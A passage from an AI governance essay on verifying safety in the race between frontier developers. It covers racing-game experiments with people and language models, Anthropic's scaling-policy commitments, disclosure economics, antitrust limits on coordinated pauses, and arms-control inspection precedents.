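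The findings about the rival come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their planned tests found nothing. In a regression that accounts for race position and the player's own earlier choices, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. Another regression, which allows each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, gives a smaller estimate that narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the association may therefore come from pairs that settled into unsafe play together.

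The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe move. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if position made no difference, was 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the estimate falls to 21% and the p-value rises to 0.113. When the player had just played unsafe, the estimates instead show slightly more unsafe play by those further ahead. Position is also hard to separate from conduct in this game, because players get ahead by making unsafe moves.

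In every treatment, players saw an accurate display of the rival's last move, accumulated risk and exact position. About 58% of moves after the first round were still unsafe. Accurate information about a rival's conduct was therefore not enough to produce restraint in a game where players couldn't make binding agreements and could respond to an unsafe rival only through their own later moves. Because no group played without this information, the experiment can't show whether it made players safer or less safe.

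The players were also strangers competing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a careless AI developer could harm many other people. The researchers note that earlier tournament experiments often found more risk-taking when people had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize, although the results depended on the contest's details.

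### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table compares seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. Its last column shows which fact best predicted an unsafe move after the first round.

| Player | Unsafe moves | Strongest predictor |
|---|---|---|
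| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance from the rival |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

The predictors are associated with unsafe play but not shown to cause it, and some are unreliable. GPT-5-nano played unsafe so rarely that the statistical model could not predict when it would, so its apparent sensitivity to distance means little. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

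People varied much more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found that people used all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns. A model with a human-like average may therefore be a poor guide to how people would race.

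Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no relationship with how they played.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. With the most risk-seeking descriptions, it played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably occurred because unsafe moves put players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to how often it played unsafe.

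It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, which is not one of the seven models. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the game after a move only 22% of the time. Five of the seven models are small or fast versions, so the results are weak evidence of how their developers' strongest systems would behave. Like the human players, the models always saw accurate information about their rivals.

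### When players can deceive each other

Role-playing games more closely resemble a race in which competitors hide what they are doing. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

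In the games, company teams generally raced one another. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Even when teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to establish trust, and deception was common. Government teams were slow to act and mostly reacted to events. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

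These observations fit the view that an agreement is fragile when the parties can't check it. They also suggest that leaving rivals to find out about each other's progress on their own is dangerous, since a team that steals a model both learns how advanced its rival is and gains the rival's capabilities.

But this is weak evidence. It rests on the experience and judgement of three people who ran the game, even though an independent specialist led the questioning. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, so its rules and the facilitators' guidance may encourage the dynamics the facilitators describe. Their recollections also can't show how the same teams would have behaved if they could have verified one another's promises.

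### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI developers have written some of these responses into their own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, distinguishes between safeguards the company expects to achieve whatever its rivals do and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the stricter ones on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

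*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

The new policy includes commitments that depend on competitors, and the two that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) applies that term if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation. The commitments themselves are the same in both versions.

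| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
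| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | No specific commitment to delay |

The commitment in the first row lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The one in the second row requires Anthropic to "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". The last row follows from the limits of the other rows and is not one of Anthropic's scenarios. Since Version 3.1, in April 2026, the policy has also stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances.

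OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under that version, evidence that the rival did have comparable safeguards would have removed this reason for an adjustment, even if the release put the rival far ahead.

### How evidence would change Anthropic's obligations

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models. If audits give strong evidence that both rivals have contained the risk, Anthropic's commitment requires it to match their protection, even if that means a delay. If one rival refuses an audit and Anthropic has no other strong evidence about its safeguards, the commitment doesn't apply, because it requires evidence about every close competitor. Reports from embedded evaluators could help provide the missing evidence.

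Evidence about how close rivals are can raise or lower the safety standard a developer has to meet. If Anthropic gets clear evidence that its rivals are far behind, it has to make a strong safety case before it continues. If it later learns that a rival has nearly caught up, that obligation ends. If it also learns that every close rival has strong safeguards, it has to match them, but evidence about position alone creates no new obligation. *Racing to the Precipice* likewise predicts that a leader takes less care as its lead shrinks.

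Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only when it has strong or clear evidence, so it has the fewest obligations to delay when it knows little. Better verification could therefore require it to delay in cases where it otherwise would not have to. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will "not have enough information" to know which scenario applies. It hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety work, which would make the commitments more useful.

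Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough. If it wanted to continue, it would have a reason to overestimate how close its rivals were or to demand more proof of their safety. These clauses show what Anthropic says it would do, but the commercial pressure to continue may be strongest when the clauses matter most.

### An experiment that could separate the two effects

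Researchers could adapt the 2026 game to test whether knowing a rival's conduct affects players differently from knowing its position. Hiding one of these would not work, because players could work it out from the other. A player who has advanced 7.5 steps in six rounds must have made three unsafe moves, and someone who sees every move can calculate the distance between the players.

To break this link, the experimenters could give each player a random head start and add a little random progress in each round. They could then assign pairs to four groups: one would see the rival's moves, one the distance between the players, one both, and one neither. If verifying conduct encourages restraint, players who see their rival's moves should play safe more often than those who see nothing, especially when the rival plays safe. If knowing the position is dangerous, players who learn that the race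 is close should play unsafe more often than players in equally close races who don't know it.

Assigning head starts at random would also test whether falling behind causes unsafe play, since a player's position would no longer depend only on earlier choices. The experiment would need about 135 people per group, or 540 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the 10% and 60% risk groups. It would probably need more, because paired players influence each other.

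Another set of pairs could promise to play safe and lose the prize if a check showed they had cheated. This would test verification with consequences, which the original game lacked.

Volunteers may not behave like the people who run AI companies. Researchers could give managers and safety staff at those companies a written scenario about a model awaiting release, and randomly vary whether the scenario includes an estimate of a rival's progress, an audit of the rival's safeguards, or both. Each participant would decide how long to delay the release. Their answers would be hypothetical, but would show how such people might apply a policy like Anthropic's.

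## Will competing developers share evidence, and may they?

Economists have a reason to expect developers to publish good evidence even if nobody demands it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers will take silence as a sign of poor quality, and almost every seller will end up disclosing. A developer that wants customers, regulators or rivals to think it careful has much the same incentive to disclose.

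### How silence comes to look bad

Suppose each developer has a safety quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and can publish a report that proves it. A developer gains one point for each point of quality others believe it has. If everyone stays silent, others assume the average, 50, so any developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer at 0 has no reason to publish.

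Publishing usually has a cost, which Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added to the argument. If developers below some quality t stay silent, others assume a silent developer has quality t/2. A developer exactly at t gets t/2 by staying silent and t − c by publishing at a cost of c, so it is indifferent when t = 2c.

| Cost of publishing (c) | Who stays silent | Average quality of silent developers |
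|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically nobody | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 40 | Those below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

For an AI developer, the largest part of c may be the competitive information the report reveals. When c is 10, silence lowers others' estimate of a developer from 50 to 10. When c is 40, most developers are silent and many of them are careful, so silence lowers the estimate only to 40 and a rival learns little from it.

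Unravelling also stops early if some developers have no evidence to publish, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose publishing is free, but a quarter of developers have never tested their systems and others can't tell which ones. Developers that scored below 33 can then stay silent and pass for untested ones. Requiring every developer to run the test would prevent this, even if they could keep the results private. Unravelling also requires that others can see who is silent. METR's pilot did not meet this condition, because companies could leave it silently.

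The argument also assumes that a high-quality developer always wants others to know its quality. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where this is false because the other side would use the knowledge to demand more. For example, if a developer proves it can meet a strict standard cheaply, the regulator may impose that standard. In some equilibria, the party with the evidence ends up worse off than if it could not disclose anything. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) adds that someone who decides what to reveal after seeing the facts can never do better than someone who can commit to the best reporting rule in advance. Developers may therefore gain by agreeing to a rule before they know their results, although the rule that suits them best might still hide some results.

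### Leaders and laggards

A leader usually loses more than a laggard by publishing a report, because rivals most want to copy the leader's methods. Suppose c is 40 for the leader and 10 for a laggard. A leader with a safety quality of 70 stays silent, while a laggard with a quality of 25 publishes. Observers who know both values of c will estimate the silent leader's quality at 40. If they wrongly think the leader would lose as little as the laggard by publishing, they will estimate it at 10. A rival that would have matched the leader's care might then rush because it took the leader's silence as a sign of carelessness.

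The leader also has reasons to publish. Proof of a wide lead may persuade a laggard that cutting corners won't help, although proof of a narrow one may do the opposite. Recruitment provides another reason, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says, without giving figures, that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example.

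A lagging developer has fewer secrets to protect, but its report may show investors and customers how far behind it is. If its safeguards are strong, it might also want to prove this to the leader. If the leader were Anthropic, that proof could trigger Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals' safeguards and so slow Anthropic down, but only if every other close competitor supplied proof too.

### "I will if you will"

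Reciprocity can make disclosure worthwhile when publishing alone is not. Suppose each of two developers gains 30 points from seeing the other's safety records. A developer that reveals its own records loses 10 points if its rival uses them only to judge compliance, and 40 if the rival also uses them to compete. Swapping records with no limit on their use leaves each developer 10 points worse off, so neither will agree to it. If the records can be used only to judge compliance, the swap leaves each 20 points better off. But each would gain 30 by seeing its rival's records and withholding its own, so they still face a prisoner's dilemma.

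Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) proposes a solution for computer agents that can read each other's programs before acting. Each program can contain a rule such as "if your program would reveal its information and follow the agreed plan, I will do the same; otherwise I will reveal nothing." Neither agent can then get the other's information without revealing its own, or get it and depart from the plan. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such agents can, without a mediator, reach outcomes that cannot be improved for both. Each program occasionally cooperates without checking the other, so that the two do not simulate each other forever.

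*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that this requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. Companies have no source code that fixes their future decisions, so they would need substitutes. Two companies might each deposit their records with a third party, which would confirm that both sets are genuine and complete before releasing either. A contract could set penalties for misuse.

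The limit on use is the hardest part to enforce, because a manager who has learned a rival's release date can't forget it when planning the company's own. It would be safer for the third party to keep the records and release only the answer to an agreed question. If this cut the cost of disclosure from 40 to 15 in the earlier example, the quality below which developers stay silent would fall from 80 to 30.

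### Competition law in the United States and Europe

Two developers that arrange such a swap are making an agreement between competitors, which the law may forbid. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a joint slowdown, explains that courts treat price fixing and bare limits on output as illegal per se, regardless of any benefits. Courts judge most other arrangements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

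An exchange of information by itself usually falls under the rule of reason, although it can also be evidence of a hidden agreement on prices or output. The kind of information matters a great deal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts technical warnings, such as an attack's signature, with information about prices, output, costs or strategic plans.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, and in a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough. An arrangement can be exempt if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves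 substantial competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and may learn only later that the European Commission disagrees.

In *AI & antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) assessed fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers under EU law and concluded that several could infringe Article 101. The fourteen range from sharing windfall profits to helping a competitor in order to end a race. OpenAI promises the second kind in its Charter, which commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

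The table applies the general rules to the kinds of cooperation that matter for verification. A court would look at the details of each arrangement.

| What the developers do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about an attack or a flaw in a safeguard | Low | The warning is technical and leaves each free to compete |
| Let the same auditor examine each of them separately | Low if the auditor reports only verdicts | Neither learns the other's plans |
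| Exchange unreleased capability scores or release dates | Higher | Each could predict the other's moves and adjust its own |
| Promise each other to train more slowly or delay releases | Highest | A court may see a limit on output |

Competing developers that share an auditor still face antitrust risk if the auditor passes information between them. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two American appeal court decisions on software that recommends prices. Both depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. British regulators are also investigating whether large hotel chains shared information through a data company they all used. These cases concern commercial data, so they apply to AI auditors only by analogy, but they suggest that an auditor should keep its clients' records separate.

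Leading developers already exchange the less sensitive kinds of information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in early 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March of that year, the Forum announced that all of them had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Cybersecurity companies have shared similar information about vulnerabilities and threats for years. A warning about a dangerous capability is more sensitive because it may reveal to rivals how advanced an unreleased model is. Sharing such warnings doesn't show that a member followed a safety rule, and the agreement doesn't bind developers outside the Forum.

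### Why an agreement on pace is riskier

A developer may decide on its own to slow down for any reason, including a rival's warning about a danger. The legal problem begins when the two developers promise each other to slow down. Holland & Knight note that a court would view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from joint investment in safety research with separate timetables.

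A good motive may not protect developers under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Developers who argued that competition was making AI unsafe would be offering a similar defence.

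Verification makes an agreement on restraint between AI developers look more like a cartel. Members of a price-fixing cartel also face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by secretly undercutting the others. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's success depends on how well its members can detect this undercutting. The fast, reliable evidence that makes restraint rational for AI developers would therefore also help them keep prices high or products scarce. An antitrust enforcer would have to judge the agreement by what the developers were restraining, because the monitoring might look the same whatever that was.

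Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a narrower arrangement. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work on it and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They all study the danger and resume when they have adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions: a voluntary one that relies on public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a common auditor that tests all their models, and a legal requirement. The agreement is the most exposed to competition law. A June 2026 Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

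Uncertainty about the law may also discourage safer cooperation. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, people inside the leading developers worry that any collaboration could attract scrutiny, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance. Another Lawfare article makes the same case. American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, reports that the agencies began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any after comments closed in May.

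Officials have since suggested that safety work needs no special protection. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading developer with a concrete concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement, which says that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to break antitrust law. A developer can ask the department whether it would sue over a planned arrangement, but a favourable answer would not stop customers or a state from suing. Mondaq's article cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate on pace or release dates.

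### Amodei's proposal and the replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) proposes three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. In the second step, developers would adopt common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". As Holland & Knight describe it, this might mean that a model able to exploit software flaws at some agreed rate would have to pass alignment checks before its developer released it or trained it further. According to the firm, Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would require government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

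OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported some variation of it. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

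Altman soon said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then disclosed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and said that the talks needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader slowdown. If so, Lehane and Amodei could both be right about the law, since Amodei wanted a waiver for limits on the pace of development.

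Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint cites public statements and press reports but no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they use his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are false. Whatever a court decides, the case gives developers a reason to say less in public about their willingness to slow down, although such statements are one way for rivals to build trust.

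The main antitrust exemption before Congress, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the effort to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill. Companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

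### Could safety become a cover for a cartel?

The phrase in that headline comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Lawmakers and smaller technology companies share his suspicion, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

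Established developers could restrain competition by, for example, writing a safety test that their own models pass easily and a newcomer's do not. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold influences when its competitors' models may reach the market. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy compliance costs would crush new companies, and that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic.

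The form of a limit also affects who benefits. Suppose a leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 80, and both agree to improve by no more than 10% a year. After two years at that rate, they stand at 121 and about 97, so the gap has grown. If they instead agreed to a ceiling of 120, the follower could catch up. A ceiling is harder to criticize for protecting the leader, but it would lead to a closer race once the developers lifted it.

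These objections are weaker against a common auditor that tests whether each developer kept its own promises, and strongest against private agreements on pace. Developers could avoid such agreements if a government set the limits, because each company could obey the law without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Large companies might still shape the law in their favour. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let a federal official license independent assessors and the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei himself proposed legislation in his November essay, covering audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

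Private coordination was still an open question that month, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needs special protection or existing law is enough. An American exemption would settle only part of the question for companies that sell worldwide. Article 101 applies to agreements that restrict competition within the EU, even if the companies make them in California. Chinese developers would also still be free to continue at full speed.

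## What have rival states been willing to let each other check?

An agreement covering American and Chinese developers would need both governments to take part, and each would want to check the other. Rival governments have accepted inspections, even of nuclear weapons, when they could limit what the inspectors learned.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. Each could estimate the size of the other's tests with distant seismometers, but the estimate depended on the rock beneath the test site. Rock under the American site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet tests look larger than they were. American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and for years neither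 country ratified the treaty.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at its own test site. The scientists ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. Comparing this with seismic readings of the same explosion helped them correct their estimates of other tests. The two countries agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December. A cable so close to a bomb could also pick up signals that revealed the bomb's design, so the rules allowed the host to block those signals.

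A similar experiment could improve compute accounting. Inspectors who estimate a data centre's computing from its power use have to guess how close its chips come to their peak speed. If each country measured the power used by one agreed training job at the other's data centre, both could then make better estimates remotely. The job could use a published model and public data, so neither side would have to reveal its own methods. But inspectors would need a new measurement for each generation of chips, whereas the rock under a test site hardly changes.

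### Watching the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could easily watch the two countries destroy their existing missiles, but had more difficulty confirming that they made no new ones. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage.

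Up to 30 American inspectors lived near the Votkinsk factory and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They could X-ray part of a missile inside its canister and look inside a few canisters each year. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah on similar terms. Neither group had the right to enter the production halls.

Network taps at the edge of a data centre follow the same principle, and so would counting chips as they leave a factory. However, the inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, whereas an AI chip fits in a coat pocket and a model can leave a building on a few disks.

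Inspections at the factory gates ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. The United States later accused Russia of developing a new missile that broke the treaty, and withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement with temporary inspections could have the same weakness, since a state could wait for the inspectors to leave before breaking it.

### Covering up the rest of the plant

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, enter commercial factories that make pesticides, plastics or medicines, because many ordinary chemicals are also ingredients of weapons. Chemical companies helped work out the rules, partly to protect their production methods.

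The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings to visit instead of visiting all of them. When inspectors analyze a chemical sample, the host can limit the test to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists and their breakdown products. The inspectors then learn whether the plant has a listed chemical, but not what else it makes. A closed computing cluster that re-ran a developer's work and disclosed only an agreed answer would protect secrets in much the same way.

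A host that restricts access has to offer another way to show compliance. This gives inspectors some protection against a government hiding a violation, but they still have to decide whether the alternative is good enough.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention start from the sites and chemicals that governments declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and destroyed its declared stockpile under international supervision. Investigators for the organization that enforces the convention later concluded that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. A right to inspect undeclared data centres might likewise deter little if governments thought using it would cause too much diplomatic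 trouble.

### When inspectors would have learned too much and proved too little

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would require declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

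American officials argued that the inspections would not make them much more confident that other countries were complying, but could expose trade secrets and research on defences against biological attack. Both objections come from the technology itself. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. A laboratory can also destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a tiny sample after they leave. An inspection that found no violation would therefore have been weak evidence of compliance, even if the inspectors had seen a great deal.

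Secrecy alone did not defeat the protocol. Chemical companies also had secrets, but inspectors could protect those secrets and still learn something useful. The trade-off between transparency and security was much worse for biology because even very intrusive inspections might have missed a weapons programme.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds several plausible similarities between verifying nuclear and AI agreements. Both involve companies as well as governments. In both, inspectors have to protect sensitive information while watching for well-funded cheating, and they have to account for all of a country's equipment with both civilian and military uses.

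Baker is fairly hopeful that rules on AI development could be verified when the development needs thousands of specialized chips. With enough preparation, this might be no harder than tasks that nuclear inspectors have managed. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also have to set up an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly when leaders wanted to.

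The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on nuclear material that states had declared until inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's members approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. This took six years, even though the agency already had trained staff and laboratories.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make this record less encouraging. A government that destroys a missile has to build another to replace it, but one that deletes a model may still have a copy on another disk. Inspectors therefore can't count models as they counted missiles. They have to watch the chips used to train and run models, and that won't help with a model small enough to run on ordinary computers.

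The chips also have permitted uses, so an AI chip arriving at a data centre proves very little, whereas a single SS-20 missile leaving Votkinsk would have proved that the Soviet Union was cheating. The same chip could be used to answer customers' questions and, later that day, to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to keep checking how the chips were being used, and an agreement would need a kind of hardware evidence that no arms control treaty has required on this scale.

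AI progress could also outpace negotiations. The nuclear test limit took 16 years to come into force, and negotiators spent about six years on the INF Treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, as in the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite, it would fall by a factor of 729 during six years of negotiations. A training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP proposed at the start would by the end allow a model as capable as one that had originally needed about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

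Members of an AI agreement would need a way to change its limits without renegotiating the whole text. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, but members did not use it until 2019, the year after an attack in England with a nerve agent that was not on the lists.

Very large training runs require equipment that comes from a few factories, so the INF and chemical weapons inspections are useful guides for verifying a limit on them. A ban on certain algorithms or small experiments would be closer to the failed biological weapons protocol, because a team could hide the work in an ordinary office and a search could expose much of its other research.

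### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States have agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. They announced this after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026).

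The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces the same dialogue and channel. It calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and says both leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese list refers to "AI" throughout and does not mention an agreement on the name. Neither text provides for inspections or limits AI development.

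Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the US-China AI dialogue and have already held a first session, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Bessent suggested that later sessions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

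Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear in September what kind of incident would lead either country to use the channel, or what it would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel was still not operating in mid-November, and officials relied on direct contact with each other, according to Reuters' sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

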